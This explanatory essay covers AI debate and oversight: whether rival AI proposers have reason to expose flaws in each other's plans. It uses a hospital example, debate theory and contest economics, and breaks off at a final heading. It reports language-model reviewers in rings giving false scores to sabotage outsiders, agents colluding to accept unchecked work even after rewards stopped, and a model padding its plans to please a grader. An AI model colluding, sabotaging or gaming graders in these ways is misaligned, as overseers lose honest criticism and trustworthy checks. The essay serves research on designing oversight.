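# Whether rival AI proposers have incentives to expose flaws in each other's plans

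## Rival proposers, a judge and the criticism between them

An AI system can write a plan that the person who asked for it lacks the time and expertise to check. As one remedy, AI safety researchers have proposed a competition in which several systems each submit a plan for the same task, the systems or outside reviewers criticise the plans, and a judge selects one. How much the judge learns from the criticism depends on what the critics stand to gain. A system with its own plan in the contest has a reason to disparage the others. It may reveal a real flaw, but it may also make a vague attack or a false accusation, or stay silent, depending on the payoffs and on what the judge can verify.

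A hospital that wants to move its patient records to a new computer system makes a convenient example. The process would run like this:

1. The hospital sets the task: transfer every record, lose none, and keep the wards working in the meantime.
2. Two AI systems, A and B, each submit a plan. Plan A copies all the records over one weekend and, if the copy fails, restores the old system from its backup. Plan B moves one department at a time over several months, which costs more.
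3. The systems criticise each other's plans. System B writes that plan A relies on a backup that nobody has ever tested. System A replies, and complains in turn about the cost of plan B. Other AI systems with no plan in the contest may add criticisms.
4. A judge, say the hospital's head of IT, reads the plans and the criticisms and selects a plan. Some versions of the rules also let the judge reject every plan.
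5. Technicians, or other AI systems, carry out the winning plan.

Systems A and B are proposers, meaning AI systems that submit a plan and receive a reward if the judge selects it. The judge may be a person or another AI system. A critic is whoever points out flaws, so system B is both a proposer and a critic, while an outside reviewer is only a critic. A flaw is a feature of a plan that, if the judge understood it, would make the judge value the plan less. The untested backup counts as a flaw even if it would have worked, because a head of IT who knew it was untested would value plan A less.

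A reward here is a score that a system receives during training for what it produces. The training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A proposer has an incentive to do something if doing it would get a higher score, so enough training would tend to produce that behaviour.

### Independent critics and rival critics

This arrangement draws on two proposals, which give the critic's job to different parties. In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler argues against the picture of a single powerful AI agent that both plans and acts, with plans that may be internal and effectively secret. He suggests dividing the work. Generative models, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots, produce diverse plans on request, most of which go unused. Diverse critics help select among them. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps,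 within budgets and schedules, while other mechanisms monitor the results and guide revisions. Because other systems have to act on a plan, the model that produces it must write it in a form they can follow, and Drexler treats a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection.

Drexler describes the mechanisms that compare and evaluate plans as independent. But these mechanisms are roles, and he says large models of any capability could fill any or all of them. This leaves open whether one model may both write and criticise the plans.

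The other proposal, from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), is a training method in which two AI systems argue over "a question or proposed action" before a human judge. Both systems see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. Each system is trained to maximise its probability of winning. After training, the systems can answer without a debate, whereas the head of IT in the hospital example hears the criticisms before an actual decision.

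Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge, who had not thought of the passport, would have chosen Bali if the debate had ended before Alice's objection, and Alaska if it had ended just after, without knowing that the passport could be expedited. The exchange stops when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

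This game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Irving and colleagues also consider a graded version in which the judge gives one debater a score from −1 to 1 and the other debater gets the negative of that score. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for its answer and nobody opposes it. The hospital would have been using consultancy if it had asked only system A, and system A had defended its weekend plan to the head of IT unchallenged.

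In debate, the critic is the rival, whereas Drexler's evaluators are separate from the systems that wrote the plans. An outside critic has no plan to protect, so it loses nothing by praising plan A or reporting that both plans are bad. But it also gains nothing by finding the untested backup unless its training rewards that. System B needs no extra reward, because anything that discredits plan A helps plan B. However, system B has just as much incentive to discredit plan A when plan A is the better plan.

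### Why a rival might name the flaw

The debate method rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical matter, which may hold in some settings and fail in others. The corresponding hope for plans is that flaws are easier to confirm than to find. The head of IT may read all of plan A without wondering whether anyone has tested the backup. Once system B raises the point, the head of IT can settle it by checking the maintenance logs for an hour. A judge who would never have found the flaw can still act on it, and system B has a reason to look for it. The judge can also handle long plans, because Irving and colleagues let debaters show small parts of a large answer, so the judge reads only the disputed passage.

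They supported the hope with an analogy to complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve and to check, and with a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were picked at random, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. Two programs then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. When both had to name their digit in advance, the honest program won on 88.9 per cent of the images. When the dishonest program could instead adapt its claim to the pixels already shown, the figure fell to 74.4 per cent. Similarly, in the hospital, a proposer that has committed itself to a written plan is easier to challenge than one that can revise the plan under criticism.

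The experiment favored honesty in one important way, because neither program could lie about what a pixel showed, although either could choose pixels to mislead. Irving and colleagues illustrate the general point with a coin toss. Two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether the coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals it.

Criticisms of plans can be checkable or uncheckable. A checkable flaw is one that the judge can confirm with reasonable effort once somebody has pointed it out. An untested backup is an example, since the hospital either has a record of a successful trial restore or does not. An uncheckable accusation is a claim about a plan that the judge can neither confirm nor refute before deciding. Suppose system B writes that nurses will make more medication errors in the months after a sudden weekend switch. The head of IT may find this plausible, but no log or trial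 will settle it before the decision is due. The accusation may well be true, since "uncheckable" describes only what the judge can establish. Whether a claim is checkable can also depend on the deadline. If the maintenance logs have gone missing, only a trial restore will show whether the backup works, and a two-day trial is feasible if the decision is due next month but not if it is due tonight.

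### Why it might not

A proposer earns its reward when the judge selects its plan, and informing the judge is only one way to achieve that. System B might do just as well by writing that plan A gambles with patients' lives, without mentioning the backup. If plan B also relies on the backup, system B may do better not to mention it. Much depends on the judge. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a web page that shares the paper's title, compares the judge to a jury hearing expert witnesses. It acknowledges that humans might be poor judges, either because they cannot settle even the simplest disputed facts or because they believe what they want to believe.

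Rewarding a model for a grader's approval can improve its plans and also encourage padding. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that trained a language model to write research plans. A frozen copy of the original model graded each plan against a list of requirements hidden from the plan-writing model and against seven general guidelines, one of which demands that the plan have no overlooked flaws. There was no rival and no opposing critic. Human experts in machine learning preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70 per cent of the research goals. In early runs, however, the plans also grew much longer. A longer plan is more likely to touch on each item in the list, and language models acting as judges tend to favour length. The team noticed the padding and had to impose a strict limit on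 the length of the final plan.

Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, puts the doubt into a small mathematical model. An AI system knows the true answer to a question and a human does not. The system's payoff is

U = I + ε · U_human,

where I equals 1 if the human adopts the system's answer and 0 otherwise, U_human equals 1 if the human ends up right and 0 otherwise, and ε is a number, positive or negative, for how much the system cares about that. The human begins with an opinion and moves towards whichever answer the system supports, without allowing for the fact that the system picked the evidence. Take a human who considers one answer 90 per cent likely and the other 10 per cent, when the second is true. In the model, one piece of evidence multiplies the odds of the supported answer by roughly 2.7. Honest support therefore lifts the true answer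 only to about 23 per cent, the human still chooses the false one, and the system gets nothing. Had it backed the favourite it would have earned 1. This single-system case is consultancy in all but name.

Adding competitors does not reliably make the systems more honest in Sornwanee's model. The model has a question with two possible answers, where the true answer is slightly easier to support and the systems slightly prefer the human to be wrong. The systems state their answers in turn and, if they disagree, argue over many rounds. With two systems, both tell the truth, because a false answer from the first would lose to a true answer from the second. With three, all give the false answer. The human adds up the evidence on each side, so two systems that agree on a falsehood can outweigh a lone dissenter, and the third does better by joining them. The same pattern holds for larger even and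 odd numbers, and it reverses if the truth is slightly harder to support and the systems slightly prefer the human to be right. These results are not a sound basis for choosing how many proposers to use in practice, because the systems can only support their own answers and never attack another's, so the model leaves out the criticism that is supposed to make rivalry useful. The model does show that competition for the human's choice, without such criticism, does not guarantee honesty in general.

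### Contests between AI-written ideas

Google's Co-Scientist already runs a similar contest between scientific hypotheses and research proposals. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, calls it the most ambitious system to select ideas by debate and tournament. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), published in May alongside a paper in *Nature*, describes a group of specialised agents that all use the company's Gemini model. A generation agent proposes hypotheses, and a reflection agent reviews them for correctness, quality and novelty. A ranking agent then runs what the company calls an "idea tournament", in which it compares pairs of hypotheses through simulated scientific debates and turns the results into Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. Another agent refines and combines the leading hypotheses, which then re-enter the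 tournament. Most of the system's computation goes into verifying hypotheses against scientific literature and data.

Google is opening the system to individual researchers through a tool called Hypothesis Generation. According to Google's *Gemini for Science*, the tool supports its claims with clickable citations, which makes them easier to check.

Other research systems also include a critic. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) argues that a model that proposes an idea has "no structural incentive to disconfirm it", so its system includes an agent called the Contrarian, which looks for weaknesses in hypotheses before any experiment runs. In the system from *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), the critic reads the current draft and a summary of the latest discussion but has no access to the full debate history, and the final proposal lists unresolved concerns as limitations. Both systems assign criticism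 to a separate agent, which makes them closer to Drexler's independent critics than to debate between rivals.

Success in a tournament shows that a hypothesis persuaded the system's own reviewers, but not that it is true. Google's researchers did test some of Co-Scientist's hypotheses in the laboratory, trying candidate drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, on cell lines. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that human experts guided that work and decided which experiments came first, so a winning proposal still had to go through people before it was carried out. In August 2026 Schmidgall and colleagues linked proposal and experiment more closely by connecting Co-Scientist to a semi-automated chemical reactor and having it design a safe route to a class of layered materials called MXenes (*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini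 in the Real-World*, 2026). The run yielded a layered material with key structural similarities to the target. In such a setup, a flaw that every critic misses can go from the written proposal into a working reactor.

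## When exposing a rival's flaw raises a proposer's chance of winning

System B has noticed that nobody ever tested the backup that plan A relies on. It can tell the head of IT, attack plan A in general terms, or leave plan A alone and argue for plan B. If it is rewarded only when the judge selects plan B, its best option is the one that gives plan B the highest chance of selection, after accounting for the effort any criticism takes.

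Let selection be worth 1, and suppose the two plans start level, so that silence wins half the time. Compared with silence, exposing the flaw is worth

q · g − r · l − c.

The judge understands and confirms the criticism with probability q, which raises system B's chance of winning by g. The criticism confuses or annoys the judge with probability r, which lowers that chance by l. The effort of finding and explaining the flaw, measured on the same scale as g and l, is c.

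Suppose, using invented figures, that the head of IT would confirm the missing test 80 per cent of the time, raising system B's chance of winning from 50 to 85 per cent. Exposing the flaw also carries a 10 per cent risk of annoyance, which would lower that chance by 20 percentage points, and finding the flaw counts as a loss of 3 points. Exposure is then worth 28 − 2 − 3 = 23 points. A vague attack, such as the claim that plan A gambles with patients' lives, takes no effort to write. If it works 20 per cent of the time, adds 20 points when it does and carries the same risk of annoyance, it is worth 4 − 2 = 2 points, so system B should name the backup. But if the maintenance logs are missing and the chance of confirmation drops to 15 per cent, exposure is worth only a quarter of a point, and the vague attack is better.

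The chance of confirmation also depends on how much the judge discounts criticism from a proposer with its own plan, and the gain shrinks if plan B has the same flaw. The effort of finding a flaw matters mainly before the search, so a proposer that has already found one by chance may expose it even if it would never have looked for it.

Economists have studied the same choice in sport, business and politics. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, define sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's likelihood of winning. In their standard model, a contestant keeps attacking until the next bit of effort no longer pays for itself:

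(increase in the chance of winning) × (winner's prize − loser's prize) = increase in cost.

This definition covers true criticism as well as smears, and Chowdhury and Gürtler note that exposing a politician's lies is a form of sabotage that can benefit society. Narrowing the gap between the winner's and the loser's reward to deter false accusations would therefore deter true ones too, and would also weaken the incentive to do good work. The incentives to attack and to work both grew in Spanish football when the league raised the reward for a win from two points to three. Teams fielded more attackers and more defenders, and committed more fouls. A developer who cut the reward for winning would expect fewer smears, but also fewer exposed flaws and less effort on the plans.

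### When an inconclusive debate costs both sides

The AI safety researcher Vojtěch Kovařík has argued that debaters need a fully adversarial reward if they are to point out flaws that are real but hard to explain. Abram Demski quotes this argument in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* before disagreeing with it. Kovařík considers penalising both debaters when the debate is inconclusive and rewarding both when they both propose good solutions. Either change might improve an ordinary human discussion, but it gives the debaters a shared interest, which may conflict with pointing out a flaw.

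Suppose that system B has a 50 per cent chance of winning if it stays silent. If it explains a subtle flaw in plan A, it wins 48 per cent of the time, loses 32 per cent of the time and leaves the head of IT confused 20 per cent of the time. If confusion counts as a draw worth half the prize, speaking is worth 48 + 10 = 58 per cent of the prize on average, so system B does better to speak. If both sides lose when the head of IT is confused, speaking is worth only 48 per cent, and system B does better to stay silent. With these numbers, speaking is better than silence only if confusion is worth more than a tenth of the prize to system B.

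A rule that lets the judge reject every plan can have the same effect. A confused head of IT may decide to keep the old records system, and if neither proposer then earns anything, both have a reason to avoid confusing objections. Giving each proposer half the prize after a rejection would make the rewards zero-sum and remove this reason to withhold true criticism that is hard to explain. But it would also reward deliberate confusion, because a proposer with only a 20 per cent chance of winning would raise its expected reward from 20 to 50 per cent of the prize by confusing the judge into rejecting both plans.

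Demski reaches the opposite conclusion because he worries about the debater who is already losing. If the judge only gives a verdict at the end, that debater has an incentive to keep inventing objections, even if they are very unlikely to succeed. He proposes that the judge score each statement as it is made. A debater gets 1 point for a statement that seems to defeat the opponent's last one, and the opponent loses 2 points. A debater who concedes gets 0 points. The debaters' combined score is not constant, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

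The penalty is 2 points because a penalty of 1 would still reward lying. A convincing false objection earns 1 point at once, and with a 1-point penalty, a refutation would only take that point away. If the debate has a probability p of ending before the opponent can reply, the liar would gain p points on average. With a penalty of 2, the average gain is 1 − 2(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below one half. If the debate has a 10 per cent chance of stopping after each statement, a lie that the opponent can always refute gains 0.1 points on average under the smaller penalty and loses 0.8 under the larger one.

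The larger penalty can also deter honest critics. System B earns 1 point for naming the untested backup but loses 2 if system A finds a reply that convinces the head of IT, whether or not the reply is true. Unless the debate is likely to end before system A replies, system B can expect to gain by speaking only if system A has less than a 50 per cent chance of finding such a reply. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in the discussion below Demski's essay that the first debater could therefore open with a dishonest claim and the second would concede. Demski agreed that this was "really bad", and he later added a note to the essay acknowledging that he had not given much of an argument for non-zero-sum scoring.

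Shah also made a broader objection. If every argument, honest or not, has a convincing reply, no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only stable strategy, because the game provides no way to distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones. If honest arguments eventually leave the opponent with no convincing reply, a losing debater can prolong a zero-sum debate but not win it. The case for Demski's scoring is weak either way, and Kovařík's concern about hard-to-explain flaws still applies.

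Training two systems with a zero-sum reward does not guarantee that they end up with opposed goals. Each could learn to pursue something that was only correlated with winning during training. If their goals are not exact opposites, the systems may find an outcome that suits both at the judge's expense.

Rival proposers can also cooperate when their aims are exact opposites but their beliefs differ. Suppose the hospital's instructions contain an ambiguous sentence about downtime. System A expects the head of IT to read it in a way that favours plan A, and system B expects a reading that favours plan B. Neither asks for clarification, because each thinks the ambiguity will help it win. Copies of a single model are less likely to disagree like this, since they start with the same beliefs.

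### More rivals, smaller gains

When more than two proposers compete, a critic shares the benefit of discrediting a rival. Suppose n proposers have equal chances and the judge must select one of the plans. If one proposer eliminates a rival by exposing a fatal flaw, its chance rises from 1/n to 1/(n − 1), a gain of 1/(n(n − 1)). Every other remaining proposer gains the same amount without doing anything.

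| Proposers | Chance before | Chance after | Critic's gain | Combined gain of the other survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/20 | 3/20 |

If finding the flaw takes effort worth a tenth of the prize, the search is worthwhile with two or three proposers but not with five, because each would rather wait for another to do the work. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, found the same pattern in a model of lobbying, where contestants can either strengthen their own case or damage particular rivals. Because an attack on one rival also helps all the others, he calls sabotage "a 'small number' phenomenon". A hospital that invites ten plans instead of two therefore gets more ideas to choose from but gives each proposer less reason to examine the others' plans.

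The dilution is less severe when one plan is clearly ahead. For example, plan A might have a 60 per cent chance of winning and four other plans 10 per cent each. If the proposer of one of the weaker plans eliminates plan A, and the survivors' relative chances stay the same, its own chance rises from 10 to 25 per cent. Eliminating another weak plan would raise it only to about 11 per cent. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that contestants tend to attack the strongest rival, in laboratory experiments and in data from judo and German football. Truthful attacks of this kind help a judge, since a flaw in the likely winner does the most harm. But in experiments with three players and several rounds, players worked less hard early on because a leader could expect to be attacked later. A proposer in a tournament with repeated revisions might likewise hold back its best ideas until the final round.

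Alliances between proposers restore the incentive to attack rivals' plans. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li et al., 2026) simulated machine-learning conferences in which every reviewer is also an author competing for a place. A reviewer who pushes out an accepted paper by scoring it too low frees one place, but cannot choose which rejected paper gets it. If the reviewer has one paper among 50 candidates, it has a 1 in 50 chance of getting the place. In a ring of five reviewers who each have one paper among the 50 and care about the ring's total acceptances, the same act gives the ring a 5 in 50 chance, at the same risk of an audit. The same reasoning applies to a developer that enters several plans. If two of five equal proposers count each other's success as their own, eliminating an outsider raises their combined chance of winning by 10 percentage points, whereas a proposer acting alone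 would gain 5.

Li and colleagues also ran the game with language models as the reviewers. Each conference had 50 reviewers, including two rings of five. When every author could submit the same number of papers, ring members using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sabotaged outsiders at 75 per cent of their opportunities, compared with 12 per cent for reviewers outside the rings. For Qwen3.7-Flash, the rates were 30 and 13 per cent. When ring members were told to count only their own papers, the gap narrowed to 39 against 12 per cent for DeepSeek and 26 against 15 per cent for Qwen. Since it didn't disappear, membership itself seems to have made the models more likely to sabotage outsiders. However, the instructions listed sabotage as an option, and sabotage meant giving a false score. The experiment is therefore evidence about when models will attack competitors, but it doesn't test whether they will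 look for real flaws.

### Agreeing not to attack

Suppose systems A and B each propose a plan with a flaw. If neither exposes the other's flaw, each wins 50 per cent of the time. If only B does, B wins 80 per cent of the time and A wins 20. If both do, the head of IT rejects both plans 40 per cent of the time, and each system wins 30 per cent of the time. In a single contest, B should expose A's flaw, because doing so raises its chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent if A is silent and from 20 to 30 per cent if A is not. The same reasoning applies to A, so the head of IT hears about both flaws. Rivals that expect to meet again may do better by sparing each other, since each wins 50 per cent of the time when both are silent and only 30 per cent when neither is.

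Now suppose that after each contest there is a probability d of another one, and that each system would respond to an attack by attacking in every later contest. Staying silent is then worth 50/(1 − d) in total, while attacking first is worth 80 + 30d/(1 − d), so silence is at least as good if d is at least 0.6. The systems don't need an explicit agreement, but they do need to remember past contests and recognise each other.

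If two rival systems know which contest will be their last, it might seem that they would never hold back from exposing each other's flaws. Both would attack in the last contest, since neither could retaliate afterward. They would then have no reason to hold back in the contest before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier contest, back to the first.

*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) models how strangers come to trade favourable reviews. It draws on a standard result that such cooperation need not unravel when each side is unsure what kind of player the other is.

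If the reward is strictly zero-sum and criticism takes no effort, two rivals cannot both gain from silence, because their total reward never changes. In the example, both gain because silence prevents both plans from being rejected. They could also gain by saving the effort of searching for flaws. With three or more proposers, two can stay silent about each other's flaws and expose everyone else's. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, ring members gave their allies' papers the top score in 83 to 100 per cent of the cases where they had the chance.

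Rivals can also hold back without any threat. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, modelled debaters who value true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. Some pairs settled into arguments that rarely changed either debater's mind, although both would have done better with more probing ones. These debaters were not competing for a prize, but proposers that must rewrite a plan after every confirmed flaw could have a similar reason to avoid exposing each other's flaws.

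In recent experiments, language models became lenient when checking each other's work. Shi and colleagues (2026) introduced a game in which two agents each complete a task and then accept or reject the other's work, over ten episodes. An agent may accept only after reading the other's complete work log, but the log is too long to send, so the agents should always reject. They earn points, however, when a verdict matches whether the work was correct. Since it was correct about 87 per cent of the time, accepting blindly earned an average of 8.7 points out of 10 per verdict and rejecting earned 1.3. Across ten models, agents began to accept work without the log in 93.6 per cent of runs. Later that year, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, studied the same game and trained one model with a reward based on whether it had received the evidence. The share of episodes in which both agents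 accepted fell from 65 to 1 per cent.

This leniency can persist after the rewards for it end. In *Sticky Collusion*, a small study of three models in a similar game, Cahyono (2026) waited until pairs of agents had begun to accept each other's work, then told them that the rewards had stopped. They still accepted each other's work in 56, 100 and 97 per cent of episodes, depending on the model. Erasing both agents' memories ended the behaviour, as did letting them send complete logs, after which they accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. In both studies the agents gained nothing from each other's failure, so the results do not show how rivals for a single prize would behave. Still, they suggest that an organiser should clear proposers' memories between contests and make the evidence easy to pass on.

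### Paying a critic to withdraw

A proposer can also pay a rival to stay silent. Marshall, Meurer and Richard (1994), in *Litigation Settlement and Collusion*, analysed government contests in which a losing bidder can challenge the award. Challenges are meant to enforce the rules, but the parties can settle them, which gives competitors a legal way to pay each other. The possibility of a court ruling makes the loser's threat credible. In their model of two competitors, settlement can produce collusive outcomes without repeated contests or any prior agreement.

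The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, looked for such payments in *Better Disclosure and Accountability of Settlements Needed* (1990). The parties settled 51 of 123 challenges to government computer purchases over six months in 1988, and did not disclose the terms of 25 of these settlements to the board that heard the cases. GAO identified nine cash settlements going back to 1985, totaling about $1.5 million. Government agencies paid most of the money, and GAO reports that they did so mainly to avoid delays. Winning bidders paid in two cases and a prime contractor in one, for a total of $185,000.

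Proven payments between competitors were therefore rare, although undisclosed settlements could have hidden others. Many of the disclosed settlements were also useful, because the agency agreed to correct its requirements or reconsider the bids. The agencies' payments also suggest a risk that an organiser in a hurry may pay a critic to withdraw an objection.

AI proposers could trade favours without money. System A's plan might give system B part of the work, or system A might hold back in the next contest. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a possible countermeasure, modelled on leniency programmes for cartels. The first agent to report a collusive arrangement, with the relevant logs, would escape punishment and keep or improve its reward, while later reports would earn less. Each agent would then risk its partner reporting first. According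 to the paper, this should make the method particularly effective against tacit collusion, meaning coordination without an explicit agreement. It may still fail if two proposers have only learned to leave each other's plans alone, since they may have nothing to report.

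## What rivals reveal when the judge can check their evidence

Rivals that agree not to expose each other can hide even flaws that would be easy to confirm. Economic theory is more encouraging when rivals do not collude and the judge believes only evidence that nobody can forge. System A can still keep quiet about the untested backup, but it cannot produce a record of a trial restore that never happened.

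### Facts that can be withheld but not faked

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a shrewd and well-informed judge may not need competition between interested parties to bring out all the relevant information, provided the information is verifiable. The conventional wisdom was that competition brings it out. Suppose a trial restore went well, tolerably or badly, and system A knows the result and can prove it. If the restore went well, system A shows the report. A head of IT who understands this infers from silence that it did not go well, so system A should also show a tolerable result, and silence can then only mean a bad one. This works without system B, but the head of IT has to know that there was a test to report on and which decision system A wants.

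A head of IT who has never thought about the backup will not notice that system A left it out. According to Milgrom and Roberts, competition is not generally enough to protect such a judge either, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose the judge believes whatever has been proved and draws no conclusions from silence. If the facts disclosed so far favour plan A but the full facts favour plan B, system B gains by disclosing everything, and system A then has nothing left to add that could reverse the decision. So the judge cannot end up with the worse plan as long as both proposers act in their own interest. Some facts may stay hidden, but only if they would not have changed the decision.

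This works only if system B has access to the facts. If only system A can read the maintenance logs, system B may never find out that there was no trial restore. System B must also be able to prove its claims, so accusations without evidence don't count. Finally, it must benefit from the decision that the facts support. If the hospital would do best to keep its old records system, neither proposer gains by proving it.

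### How little proof is enough

*Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) shows that a judge can often reach the truth when the speakers can prove much less than every relevant fact, even if the judge knows only that they want different decisions.

Lipman (2002), in *Language and Economics*, gives the example of a judge who must decide how much a defendant owes a claimant, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. Both parties know the right figure. The claimant wants a high award and has no evidence. The defendant wants a low one and can prove that any given wrong figure is wrong, but can prove nothing else. The judge has time for two messages. If both come from the defendant, the only party with evidence, they can leave 998 figures open.

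The judge does far better to let the claimant name a figure and the defendant reply. The judge awards that figure unless the defendant refutes it, in which case the judge awards the minimum, 1. A claimant who exaggerates gets the minimum, whereas nobody can refute the true figure, so the claimant does best to tell the truth. The judge learns the exact sum from one unsupported statement that the defendant had a chance to contradict, which is more than the judge would learn from even 500 proofs from the defendant alone.

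A written plan can give the judge the same advantage if its claims are specific enough to refute. Plan A might state that its copying tool reads every record format the hospital uses. The head of IT has no time to try every record, but system B can refute the claim with a single record the tool cannot read. If system B has searched the archive and produces no such record, the head of IT has good reason to believe the claim. System A has an incentive to write something vaguer, so the hospital has to insist on specific claims from the start.

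Lipman and Seppi extend the idea to several debaters who speak in turn. The judge provisionally accepts the first claim that comes with the required evidence, and drops it if a later debater refutes it and offers another claim with its own evidence. The judge's conclusion is the claim it holds at the end. For any two conclusions, at least one debater must prefer the first and at least one the second, but the judge need not know who prefers which. If the judge were going to reach a false conclusion, some debater would prefer the true one and could use its turn to refute the false claim and state the truth, which nobody could then refute. In the version Lipman sets out, all the debaters have the same evidence, and there is always some evidence for the truth that contradicts any false claim the judge has accepted.

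The required evidence matters because some false claims cannot be refuted. In one of Lipman's examples, debaters can show that a firm earned certain profits but cannot show that it has no others hidden. Nobody could disprove an inflated figure, so whoever claims high profits has to document them. The same problem arises with the backup if no document can prove that a trial restore never happened. The head of IT should then ask system A for the record of a restore rather than ask system B to prove there was none.

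These results assume that a false claim always has a decisive reply and a true claim never does, so they leave out Rohin Shah's worry that every argument may have a convincing reply. They also assume that the judge recognises good evidence on sight. In *Dueling Experts*, a model of partisan witnesses, the judge sometimes mistakes good evidence for bad and bad for good. Each expert presents the good evidence if it supports his side and fabricates bad evidence if it doesn't. The experts therefore always contradict each other, but the judge always receives the good evidence. In the hospital, the head of IT would receive both the real maintenance record and a misleading one, and would still have to work out which one is real.

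### When more competitors add no information

Adding more rivals may not bring out more facts. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that the effect of competition on the amount of information revealed is ambiguous in general. In their games, nobody starts with secret knowledge. Each sender (a party trying to persuade) chooses what information to produce, much as a proposer might choose which test to run on a plan.

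Competing senders never reveal less than colluding senders would if each sender can alone bring about any possible outcome that is more informative, whatever the others reveal. If the senders lack this power, competition may leave the judge with less information than collusion would.

For example, say plan A works only if the old and new records systems store dates in the same way, and plan B is better if they do not. The two possibilities are equally likely, and the head of IT will approve neither plan without knowing which is true. System A can inspect only the old records system and system B only the new one. Neither inspection alone can show whether the date formats match, so neither system has a reason to inspect unless the other does. Both may do nothing, and the head of IT would then reject both plans. If the proposers could make a deal, they would both inspect, because each would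 then have a 50 per cent chance of winning instead of none. The hospital could solve the problem by giving both proposers access to both records systems. Inviting a third proposer without that access would not help.

However, having more proposers can make each one more open about its own plan. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models similar senders who compete for one receiver by disclosing information about the quality of their own proposals. Each sender discloses more as the number of senders grows, and disclosure approaches completeness as that number grows without limit. This openness may partly make up for proposers' weaker incentive to search rivals' plans for flaws when there are more of them.

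### A judge with time for two arguments

Complete disclosure is of little use to a judge who has no time to take it in. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) works out how such a judge should run a debate. In its model, five equally important points each favour one of two debaters, and both debaters know which points favour whom. The judge wants to side with whoever has at least three points, but has time to hear only two. The debaters cannot lie and can raise only points in their own favour. The five points can be split between the debaters in 32 ways, and the best rule leads to the wrong decision in the fewest of them.

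If only one debater speaks, and wins by showing any two points, the judge errs in ten cases, which are all those where the speaker has exactly two. The judge can cut the errors to four by demanding two points from the first three or two from the last two, because a debater with three points in all must have such a pair. Hearing one point from each debater at the same moment does slightly worse, with the equivalent of five errors at best. The best procedure is to hear one debater first and then let the other reply, under a rule such as this:

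| First debater raises | Second debater wins only by replying with |
|---|---|
| Point 1 | Point 2 |
| Point 2 | Point 3 or 5 |
| Point 3 | Point 4 |
| Point 4 | Point 2 or 5 |
| Point 5 | Point 1 or 4 |

This rule leads to only three errors in 32 cases. Although the points all carry the same weight, the judge has reason to restrict which replies count. The second debater has at least one point in its favour in 31 of the 32 cases, so a judge who accepted any reply would learn almost nothing from it. Because the judge accepts only point 2 as a reply to point 1, a debater who opens with point 1 implicitly claims both, and the second debater can refute that claim only if point 2 is in its favour. Under this rule, points 1 and 3 do not answer each other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains such a pair.

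The judge need not promise to follow the rule. If the debaters expect the judge to follow it and respond in their own best interest, following it is also the judge's best choice. For instance, after an opening with point 1, the first debater has a 75 per cent chance of being right if the reply is point 3, and a 20 per cent chance if it is point 2. However, the same game has another stable outcome, in which the debaters and the judge behave differently and the judge errs in seven cases. Announcing the better rule in advance would help everyone expect the same one.

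People also seem to think a good reply should be close to the argument it answers. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students in Tel Aviv to rebut evidence that education had declined in Bangkok. The students could cite equally solid evidence of improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels, and half of them chose Manila. When another 62 students were asked to rebut the same evidence about Amsterdam, 78 per cent chose Brussels. The surveys were small and informal, and Glazer and Rubinstein call for more experiments. If the pattern holds for judges of plans, system A would do better to answer a complaint about its backup with a point about backups than with an equally important point about cost.

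A rule like the one in the table is also hard to state in ordinary words. If the judge could describe the five cities only as inside or outside the Far East, the best rule for replies would lead to seven errors. Hearing a single debater would lead to only four.

Glazer and Rubinstein note that a different procedure avoids all errors. The first debater claims three points without proving any of them, and the second debater wins only by proving that one of the three favours its own side. As in the damages case, the judge learns more from a claim that the rival can refute than from a proven point. A head of IT could use the same approach by asking each proposer for a short list of claims that its plan depends on, and asking the rival for one counterexample.

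### Using the amount of evidence on each side

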